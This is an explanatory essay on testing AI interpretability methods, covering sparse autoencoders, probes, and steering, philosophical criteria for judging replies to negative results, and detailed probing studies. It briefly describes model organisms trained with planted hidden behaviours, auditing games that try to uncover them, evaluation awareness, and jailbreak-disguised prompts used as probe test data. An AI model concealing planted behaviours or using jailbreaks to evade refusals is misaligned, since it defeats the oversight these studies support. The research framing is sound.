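# Auditing games and shared benchmarks as tests of the case for AI interpretability

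## Background: interpretability methods, their failures and the replies

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model. Developers choose the data and design the training process, but they do not design the mechanisms that training produces. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers almost never understand these mechanisms. An interpretability method reads or changes a model's internal states to explain its behaviour. With good enough methods, a developer could, for example, check a model for signs of deception or predict what it will do in untested situations.

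Some of the best-known interpretability methods have done badly when researchers have used them in practice, and their defenders have replied. Some of these replies are probably right, but defenders could give similar ones after almost any failure, so the replies carry little weight until someone works out what they predict.

### The methods

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many experiments use, each activation has 2,304 entries. Later layers work from these numbers, so if the model responds differently to a positive film review and a negative one, the activations for the two reviews must differ.

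The easiest way to look for a property in a model's activations is with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples. Suppose a company wants to know whether a prompt asks for something harmful. A researcher gathers a few thousand prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and stores the activations. Training then finds one weight for each number in the activation, so that the weighted sum is high for harmful prompts and low for the rest. The researcher has to know beforehand what to look for and needs labelled examples of it. A probe also finds only correlations, so a property may be readable from the activation even if the model doesn't use it.

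Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need no labels. They grew out of a difficulty with single neurons, which tend to respond to several unrelated things at once. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model represents far more concepts than an activation has entries, by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and using only a few at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

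x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is the activation, the f's are the concept directions, and nearly all of the a's are zero. An SAE tries to recover the directions from a large pile of activations and nothing else. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, with one number for each feature in a learned dictionary. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its number and adds up the results, which gives a reconstruction x̂. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

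loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of the numbers in z. Without the penalty, the SAE could switch on thousands of features at once and copy the activation without sorting anything. The researcher sets λ, and a larger λ pushes more of z to zero. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest numbers in z. For Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used dictionaries of 73,728 features and aimed for 80 to 320 active at a time.

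The features come unlabeled, so a person, or more often another language model, reads the texts on which each one is most active and guesses what they have in common. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, give the example of a feature labeled "Byzantine Empire", which responds to "Eastern Roman Empire", to Constantinople, and to French and Spanish phrases for the same state.

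Steering means changing a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) prompt a model with "She saw" and turn up a feature for hair. At a well-chosen strength, the model describes a girl with messy hair in a crowd, but if they turn the feature up too far, it keeps repeating the word "hair".

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers often look for circuits by patching. They run the model on "the capital of Italy is" and store its activations, then run it on "the capital of France is" and overwrite one component's activation with the stored one. If the answer shifts from Paris towards Rome, that component matters for telling the two countries apart. The experiment does not test how the model handles anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that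 the answer should be a city.

More recent methods produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle starts as a copy of the model under study and is trained on questions with known answers. A researcher can, for example, insert activations from a film review at placeholder positions in the oracle's input and ask, "Is this a positive sentiment?" A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English and another to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Closer reconstructions receive a higher reward. Like an SAE, an NLA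 learns to reconstruct activations, but it represents them as English text instead of the list z.

### Why an explanation is hard to check

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model "really" uses, so researchers cannot check an SAE's dictionary against one. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote in a 2025 post that SAEs "lack a ground truth" and that it was unclear to them whether such true concepts exist. Researchers therefore use proxies, chiefly how accurate the reconstruction is and how few features it takes.

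Reconstruction and sparsity can both look excellent when the explanation is worthless. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and exactly one active feature at a time. It could keep a separate entry for every activation, which would make its reconstruction perfect and its sparsity unbeatable, but the dictionary would be a lookup table that explains nothing.

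The labels can also be wrong, because people who read a feature's top examples bring their own concepts, and the model may be using others. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "interpretability illusion" for a convincing account that later turns out to be false. Drawing the examples from a single collection of texts can produce such an illusion, since a different collection can suggest quite another meaning for the same direction. They also warn that top examples can suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

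Fluent text is easier to read than a list of features, but it is no easier to verify. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that an NLA's training rewards a text for containing enough information to pick out the right activation, rather than for describing that activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nothing in their training objective requires the text's meaning to relate to the activation. When an NLA's text describes a model as suspecting a test, they also cannot check the description, because they cannot observe the model's beliefs. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) separates what an activation contains from what the oracle can put into words. When an oracle fails to report something, the activation may lack that information, or the oracle may be unable to express it.

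Researchers can get round these problems by creating a known answer and then hiding it. They do this with a model organism, a test model deliberately trained to have a known unwanted behaviour. One widely used family plays the word game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon", but never states it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses such models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the term to a model that researchers question, through an activation oracle, about whether it treats its situation as an evaluation. The term comes from biology, and its meaning has shifted. Sharkey and colleagues still used it for a standard model that the whole field studies, as biologists study the fruit fly, with no fault deliberately added.

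A weakness of model organisms is that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, because narrow training can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. For this reason, ordinary chat makes up 90% of the Taboo models' training data.

The other approach is to test whether an explanation is useful instead of whether it is true. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, they "should enable us to do something new today". So they looked for a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability, and compared SAEs on it with a baseline, the simpler method that an interpretability method has to beat. SAEs did poorly in comparisons of this kind in 2025, in the DeepMind post, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), and in *AxBench*, the steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues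 (2025).

### Four replies to a negative result

The task Smith and colleagues chose may not have suited the method. They tested whether a probe built on a handful of SAE features would recognise harmful requests disguised in unfamiliar ways. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of their post that this was the wrong test, because even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable features might not yield probes that generalise better. Marks would rather look at cases where someone knows that a classifier relies on an unwanted cue but has no data that isolates the cue. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies might rely on gender. With readable features, a person can find the ones about gender and delete them without any examples labelled by gender.

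The reply is therefore fairly specific. If it is right, interpretability methods will win on tasks with this structure, which a defender can name before anyone runs them. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, was not persuaded and answered in the same exchange that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should not be so hard to find.

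A second defence is that the tool is immature. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, in the essay *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, says that SAEs "kind of work now" and could work very well later. The essay suggests, among other things, using earlier tokens to decide which features to switch on and dropping the assumption that concepts are straight directions. Arad and colleagues blame how people use SAEs. Some features track what is in the input and others drive the output. People usually choose a feature by the texts that activate it, which can pick the wrong kind for steering. One of their example features is most active on the word "primary". When strongly amplified, it makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary".

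If immaturity is the problem, better SAEs or better-chosen features should narrow the gap with the same baseline on the same task, and the gap should keep shrinking as versions improve. How long to wait for that improvement is a separate question. Smith and colleagues themselves found it extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, and work continues on new variants, such as the "turn-averaged" SAE in Anthropic's June *Circuits Updates* (2026).

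Peng and colleagues offer a more principled defence. They argue that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts, and that the negative results all concern known ones. When the concept is known, as in detecting whether a text mentions dogs, a probe has a built-in advantage because the SAE's reconstruction holds less information than the original activation. But when researchers want to find out which concepts predict engagement on news headlines, they cannot train a probe for a concept nobody has thought of, because nobody can label examples of it. Unreliable features also do less harm in discovery. If a feature leads researchers to suspect, for example, that headlines with direct demands get more clicks, they can label headlines for that property themselves and test the idea without the SAE.

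On this view, investigators searching for something they cannot name should do better with an SAE than without one, a gain usually called uplift. Probes should keep their lead on named concepts. If the immaturity reply is right, that lead should shrink, so anyone who gives both replies should say which outcome would count against them. Peng and colleagues leave this partly open, since they allow that better SAEs may catch up on known concepts too.

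Another participant in the exchange with Marks likened SAEs to clustering algorithms. The participant doubted that these white-box tools, which use a model's internals, generate better hypotheses than black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs. Marks estimated that only about 35% of interpretability's expected value comes from discovery, in the sense of finding problems that nobody had anticipated.

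The last common reply is that the baseline had an unfair advantage. In steering, the baseline is often a prompt that tells the model to bring up the target topic, such as baseball. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) remarks that this "can seem unfair", because developers train these models to follow instructions. Probes have a similar advantage because they learn from labels, which SAEs don't use.

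This reply ought to be the easiest to test, by removing the advantage and seeing whether the ranking changes. Jørgensen and Hansen do part of this when they use labelled data to choose and name SAE features. Another test would use a model that resists the instruction. Prompting should fail on such a model, and steering should still work if the reply is right. But whether an advantage is unfair depends on who would have it in practice. Someone who wants a poem about baseball can just ask for one, and Jørgensen and Hansen grant that the comparison with prompting matters for most practical applications. Labelled examples are easy to get for harmful prompts, but not for a kind of deception that no one has yet seen.

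Researchers have used three kinds of test that can hold such replies to a result. In an auditing game, a format that Marks and others introduced in 2025, investigators try to discover what someone has planted in a model, and organisers can compare investigators who have a given tool with those who lack it. A shared benchmark gives different groups the same public tasks and scores for their methods, so that authors do not each choose their own test. In a comparison fixed in advance, researchers settle the task, the baseline and the result that would count as failure before they see any data.

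## When a reply to a negative result becomes a checkable prediction

Suppose an SAE probe loses to an ordinary linear probe, and a defender answers that SAEs are for discovering unknown concepts. The answer fits the result, but the defender thought of it after seeing the result and was unlikely to offer one that didn't fit. If the defender had said the same thing a month before the experiment, most people would give it more credit, even though the claim and the data would be identical. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the nineteenth century about whether it would deserve more credit.

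Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, follows the usual definitions, by which a hypothesis accommodates data it was designed to fit and predicts data it fits without having been designed to. Whether the theorist used the data to build the hypothesis therefore matters more than when the data were discovered. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, but he seems not to have used it in building the general theory of relativity, so the theory is usually said to have predicted it.

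The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why prediction seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, writes down the results and predicts that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down predictions for all 100 before the first toss and gets the first 99 right. Almost anyone would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the second person very probably has a reliable method, while the first has shown only an ability to copy results. Weak predictivism is the view that successful prediction matters because it is a sign of something else good, in this case a reliable method. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself.

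### Why a prediction may earn more credit

The philosopher Imre Lakatos observed that scientists often keep a theory after it has failed a test, and are often right to. If the earth goes round the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts that nobody could detect this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Until then, the correct reply to the failed test was that instruments were not yet good enough.

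Lakatos explained this by dividing a research programme into a hard core of central claims and a belt of auxiliary assumptions. Only the two together imply anything observable, so when a prediction fails, researchers can keep the core and change an assumption. For SAEs, the core might be that models represent concepts as directions that people can learn to read. The assumptions would include that a given dictionary is large enough, and that reading such directions helps spot harmful prompts. In the common replies to negative results, researchers mostly give up an assumption like these and keep the core.

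Lakatos (1970), in *Science as Successful Prediction*, allows such repairs if the repaired theory predicts new facts that people would not otherwise expect, and at least some of these predictions come true. He calls a programme that meets this condition progressive and one that does not degenerating. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, instead explained only afterwards why the first socialist revolution had come in backward Russia.

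Lakatos, however, set no deadline for confirming a new prediction and accepted that it may take indefinitely long, so a defender of SAEs can always ask for more time. The psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a criterion for when to allow it. As *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarises it, a theory is worth defending after a failure if it has already made precise and unexpected predictions that succeeded.

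Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, have a more statistical explanation. Real data contain noise, so a curve bent to pass through every point on a graph has captured the noise along with the pattern, and it will do badly on new points. In their example, Annie sees all the data before proposing a theory, while Penny sees only part and correctly predicts the rest. If nobody can inspect the two theories, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. If both propose the same theory, it makes no difference who saw what. Nor does it matter if someone can score both theories for fit and simplicity, for example with the Akaike criterion:

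score = log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself.

A reply to a negative result can overfit too. Suppose an SAE probe loses on 90 of 100 datasets, and a defender notices that most of the ten wins involve short texts, few labels and the model's middle layers. If the defender then claims that SAEs help under those conditions, the claim has three adjustable parts, all chosen by looking at the results. It may still be true, but nobody can compute an Akaike score for a verbal argument, so the practical check is to test the claim on new datasets.

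In *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) argues that people want evidence to test a hypothesis severely, and that novelty is not the real issue. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and very probably would not have agreed so well had it been false. Mayo draws on cases such as the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center in New York, after which nineteen callers claimed responsibility. Their claims carried little weight because anyone who had heard the news could have made them. Investigators also relied on evidence they already had, a mangled piece of truck chassis with an identification number. Such a number seldom leads to the wrong vehicle, and this one led them to the man who had rented the van.

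A prediction about the future can still be a poor test. For example, the prediction that somebody will find a use for SAEs within five years would probably come true even if SAEs were barely better than older tools.

### The view that timing is irrelevant

John Stuart Mill thought that successful predictions impress only the uninformed, and John Maynard Keynes called their special value "altogether imaginary". On their view, how well evidence supports a hypothesis depends on the content of each and on background knowledge, not on when somebody thought of the hypothesis. Keynes argued that successful predictions seem to count for more because people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis more credible.

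Colin Howson, a more recent critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pointed out that some hypotheses fitted to data are excellent. If someone draws many tickets from an urn, putting each one back, and 30% are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets in the urn are black, even though it was built entirely from them. Many Bayesians, who treat belief as a matter of probabilities, go further and hold that the evidence from observed data depends only on how probable those data were under each hypothesis.

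Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, accept this but still give severity a role. In their account, the more severe a test is, the more researchers can expect, before running it, to learn from it. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, objects that this leaves out how the hypothesis and the test were chosen, and that those choices can make a false claim look strongly supported.

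Weak predictivism seems to be enough for judging replies about interpretability, and few philosophers dispute it. Someone who knew every experiment a laboratory had run and every version of the claim its members had considered could perhaps ignore whether the claim came before or after the result. Readers of published papers know very little of this, so the timing is a useful clue for them.

### Six questions about a test

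These arguments suggest six things to ask about any test of a reply:

1. Who committed to the prediction?
2. Did they commit before the result?
3. What would have counted as failure?
4. Would a sceptic have predicted something else?
5. Was the baseline strong?
6. Was the scoring blind, or at least fixed in advance?

Someone has to commit to a prediction, because otherwise nobody has to change their mind when it fails. The philosopher Eric Barnes argues that what matters is which theory a scientist publicly endorses and on what evidence, and that a stronger endorsement makes for a stronger prediction. Marks made a commitment by naming classifiers that rely on an unwanted cue as the right place to test SAEs, but other defenders could disown it.

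Researchers usually show that a commitment came first by preregistering, or recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before the experiment. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), AI research venues do not require preregistration, and existing records vary in quality. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026), a study of the geometry of SAE features, has a public version history where anyone can check that the decision rule preceded the analysis. The result was the opposite of the prediction. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second, but the record is only in a private repository, so readers cannot check it.

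Even an honest timestamp doesn't show what the researchers had tried earlier. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that they disclose their pilot runs, including how many prompts and which models they tested. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, that researchers commit before the model for the final test exists.

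Lakatos reports Karl Popper's view that intellectual honesty means specifying precisely when one would give up one's position. "Uplift below ten percentage points, with thirty investigators on each side" is a condition of this kind, while "disappointing uplift" leaves room to argue about whether the prediction failed. A failure need not refute the whole programme, and Lakatos denied that any single experiment could, but it should count against the reply the prediction came from.

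*Heads I win, tails you lose?* reproduces a passage in which Popper admires the 1919 eclipse test of Einstein's theory because the theory ruled out results that everybody before Einstein would have expected. So when judging a prediction, it helps to ask what a sceptic would expect and how precise the prediction is. Meehl compared a forecast of three rainy days next month with a forecast of rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of wet and dry days would satisfy the first forecast, and only one would satisfy the second.

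*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation in which there are two possible explanations for how a model handles gender. The model may represent gender directly, or it may use a person's profession as a stand-in. Repeating the analysis can support either explanation. To choose between them, researchers need inputs that are unlike the training data and for which the two explanations lead to different predictions.

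The baseline matters because the second half of Mayo's requirement is that a false claim would probably have failed the test. If the rival method is a carelessly written prompt, an interpretability method can beat it without adding anything of value. A baseline is strong if somebody has tried hard to make it work, with the same data, time and money as the interpretability method. Researchers can also choose the baseline in advance. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a 2023 template by Hofman and colleagues that has researchers fix their baselines and measures before they touch the test data.

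Scoring needs protection from bias because the person judging a result may know the prediction and want it to succeed. The physicist Steven Weinberg, whom Mayo quotes, observed that a theorist who makes a true prediction does not know the result, but the experimenter does know the prediction. Dellsén sees an advantage for accommodation here, since nobody can have bent the data to fit a hypothesis that did not yet exist. Suppose a model secretly promotes one brand of tea, and an investigator reports that it "seems rather commercial". A judge who knows that this investigator had the new tool, and who hopes the tool works, may count the report as a success. This is harder if the judge doesn't know who had the tool or has to apply a written rule.

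### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator with a new tool plays an auditing game, and an observer is undecided about the tool, giving a 50% probability that it is useful. Bayes' theorem states how far a win should move the observer:

odds after the win = odds before × Pr(win | tool useful) / Pr(win | tool useless)

The fraction on the right is the Bayes factor. In an easy game, the investigator wins 75% of the time if the tool is useful and 60% of the time if it is useless, perhaps because chatting with the model is often enough to reveal the planted behaviour. The Bayes factor is 0.75/0.60 = 1.25, so odds of 1 to 1 that the tool is useful become 1.25 to 1, a probability of about 56%. In a hard game the figures are 50% and 5%, so the Bayes factor is 10 and the probability rises to about 91%.

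| | Easy game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a win if the tool is useful | 75% | 50% |
| Chance of a win if the tool is useless | 60% | 5% |
| Belief that the tool is useful, after a win | 56% | 91% |
| Belief that the tool is useful, after a loss | 38% | 34% |

Investigators with a useful tool win less often in the hard game, but a win there is much stronger evidence that the tool is useful. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the chance of winning with a useful tool and the chance of winning without useful help. A report of a win with the tool gives at most the first chance, and nobody knows the second unless some investigators play without the tool. Suppose an observer thinks a tool is equally likely to be useful or useless, and is sure that investigators win 75% of the time with a useful one. If they win 5% of the time with a useless one, a win should raise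 the observer's belief that the tool is useful from 50% to 94%. If they win 70% of the time with a useless one, a win should raise it only to 52%. When that rate is unknown, a believer and a sceptic can each assume the figure they like, and the win gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

The number of investigators also matters. If twenty people play the easy game independently with the tool and fifteen win, which is exactly the rate expected from a useful tool, belief that the tool is useful rises only to about 73%. That calculation also assumes that the 60% win rate is known exactly, but in practice organisers have to estimate it from a second group, which adds uncertainty.

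The same arithmetic shows how selective reporting can mislead readers. Suppose a team plays the hard game ten times, wins once and publishes only the win. A reader who thinks it was the only attempt will be 91% confident that the tool is useful. A reader who learns that the team made ten attempts and won at least one should be about 71% confident, because even a useless tool has a 40% chance of winning at least once in ten. A reader who sees all ten results should be only about 3% confident, since a useful tool would have won around five. A Bayesian who has the full record needs no special rule about timing. If the full record isn't available, the team can prevent much of the same problem by promising in advance to play once and publish the result.

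### Who chose the test

Mayo includes the way researchers specify a test among the choices that can bias it. Defenders of a method know its strengths and can pick a task on which it will probably look good, even if they don't mean to mislead. A win on a task they chose is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the same win on a task critics chose. A loss on a task they chose is more damaging, because they can hardly complain afterwards that it was the wrong task. After a loss on a critic's task, they can still make that complaint, and it may be correct. Marks made it about Smith and colleagues' harmful-prompt task once the results were public.

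Third parties have less reason to favour either side, though they may pick a task that neither side thinks important. Identifying a third party also takes some care. If a company develops a tool and then designs the auditing game for it, the defenders have chosen the test, even if the investigators don't know what is in the model. It is better for defenders and critics to agree on the task, the baseline and the failure condition before anyone runs the experiment. Either side can still change its mind about the task later, but it would then have to explain why it accepted the task in the first place.

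## Comparisons with simple baselines, and what was fixed beforehand

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs and released a large public collection of them, Gemma Scope, before it published its negative results in March 2025. To test the premise that useful SAEs should already make something new possible, Smith and colleagues looked for a task that had an objective score, mattered to people outside interpretability, and might give SAEs an advantage. They chose to train probes to recognise harmful requests and test them on kinds of request absent from the training data.

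### Detecting harmful requests

The team thought sparsity might help SAE probes beat ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, but did not expect them to win on familiar ones. An ordinary linear probe, also called a dense probe, puts a weight on every entry of the activation, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training data. A sparse SAE probe uses only a few features. If harmful intent is a simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and the SAE has a feature for each, a sparse probe should find those features and ignore the accidental patterns.

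The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a collection of dangerous requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The team added jailbreaks (text meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse) to some of the harmful prompts. These prompts kept their "harmful" label even if the jailbreak worked. The team also turned dangerous-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained.

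The training data included four jailbreaks and two of these harmless disguises. The out-of-distribution set, which tests probes on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, had two other jailbreaks, two other disguises and prompts from other collections. Where jailbreaks differed in strength, the team trained on the weaker ones to make the final test harder. The team used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 of the same kind for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test.

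The team scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the dense probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) prompts. Probes on a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Five features closed most of the gap to the dense probe, and with about 20, SAE probes fitted the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind. But the SAE probes' scores fell more than the dense probe's on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

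Smith and colleagues worried that their test was unfair to SAEs, because the original Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model were trained on web-style text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations in which the model replied. So they trained new SAEs from scratch on chat data, and also finetuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, and finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe. This gives some support to the reply that the tools are immature, because fixing a specific defect improved the score. Several further variations in the finetuning made no clear difference.

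Part of the remaining gap came from the SAE's reconstruction, before anyone chose any features. When the team trained a dense probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUC fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with a finetuned SAE. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that the probe needed for the unfamiliar prompts.

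The dense probe scored 0.999, which limits what the experiment can show, because even an ideal SAE probe could only have tied it. Smith and colleagues would have counted a near-tie as a good sign if the SAE probe worked in a different enough way, but they gave no number for how close it had to be. In their summary they call the sparse probes "distinctly worse" out of distribution, while in their detailed results they report a small remaining gap. A defender of SAEs could argue that a small gap from a nearly perfect baseline counts as a near-tie.

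The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team found that only the Alpaca prompts included questions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. This also helped the dense probe, which might otherwise have learned the same spurious differences, so the comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

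Afterwards the researchers were less sure that even an optimal SAE should have won. The model may not represent harmful intent as a combination of a few simple concepts, which would fit Marks's objection that this was the wrong test. Or the SAE may lack some of the right features, or represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, which would fit the reply that the tools are immature. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it counts against the claim that current SAEs make better detectors of harmful intent. Together with other groups' results, it led the team to lower the priority of SAE research.

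### Probing on 113 datasets

A single task might happen to suit SAEs badly. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the DeepMind post, collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The labels range from simple ones, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. The researchers ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta.

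To build an SAE probe, they ran the training texts through the SAE and kept the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the two labels. They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features. The baselines were five ordinary kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, trained directly on the activations.

Their main test, which they call the "quiver of arrows" test, imitates a practitioner who has several tools and must choose one before seeing the final results. For each dataset, the researchers picked the baseline with the best score on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes among the candidates and measured how much the test AUC changed. Without a rule for choosing before seeing test scores, a researcher could train probes on dozens of SAEs, report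 the best test score and mistake luck for an advantage.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little here, because a dense probe can learn nearly everything it needs from a large, clean dataset. They thought SAEs would do better under difficult conditions:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result |
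|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain from adding SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the training labels corrupted | No advantage over logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Eight datasets with altered test texts | SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression |

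In the first two conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes on as many as 40 datasets, but the average score did not rise. In the last two, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

On the task of spotting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature reached an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French. The feature apparently tracked the English phrase rather than the concept, which was what the researchers needed. When they had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French.

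### Early gains that disappeared

Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines at detecting biology-related misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest value across all tokens in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues, who had so far used only the last token, tried this method on 60 of their datasets. The SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when the SAE probes also used only the last token.

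The baselines in this new comparison still used a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues then trained a dense probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and let both the SAE probes and the baselines use either the whole prompt or the last token. The SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. The Anthropic researchers had also given their baseline the whole prompt, but took the highest value of each activation entry across tokens. This works poorly, probably because a single entry rarely means anything by itself.

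SAEs also seemed to be good at finding faults in data, but logistic regression found the same kind of fault. In a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one SAE feature often differed from the labels, and many of the disputed sentences really were ungrammatical. When the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, the majority verdict differed from 25% of the original labels. The SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences. But the two had about the same accuracy on the full set of corrected labels, so the feature must have been less accurate than logistic regression on the sentences whose original labels were right.

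In another dataset, a feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated ChatGPT's text from human text. The ChatGPT samples more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with a space. To see whether a baseline would reveal the same thing, the researchers ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it was most active on punctuation.

In both cases the researchers found the fault with an SAE first, so they already knew what to look for when they showed that a simpler method could find it. Their results show that the information was available without an SAE, but not whether someone without one would have noticed it, or how long that would have taken. SAEs also have the practical advantage that public websites already offer labels for their features. An SAE can separate several patterns, while a classifier shows only the strongest one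 it relies on.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. If SAEs fall short because the method is immature, later designs should do better. They did slightly better under standard conditions, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Better training data had helped in the DeepMind study, so together the two results suggest that the choice of data matters more than these newer designs, at least for probing.

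Other choices could still have hidden an advantage for SAE probes. All the main experiments used layer 20, where the baselines did best, and an SAE probe may suffer more than a dense one if the model represents a concept most clearly at another layer. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on SAE probes might put them ahead, and cite Gallifant and colleagues, who used several such refinements and beat baselines that used only one token. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the whole difference between the two studies' results to those baselines, since the studies also chose features and built classifiers differently. But the SAE win rate fell by more than half when the baseline improved, so a reported SAE advantage means little unless we know how much effort went into improving the baseline.

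### Comparing two models

Researchers have to name a concept before they can probe for it, whereas in model diffing they look for differences in how two models behave without knowing in advance what those differences are. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used SAEs for model diffing in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They passed both models' replies through a third model, the reader, and looked for SAE features that were active more often on one model's replies than on the other's.

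*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared an adapted version of this method with a baseline that uses no SAE. In the baseline, a language model reads pairs of replies to the same prompt and lists the differences. The baseline then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "Model A uses more tables". Both methods used replies to the same 1,000 prompts, which real users had written to chatbots.

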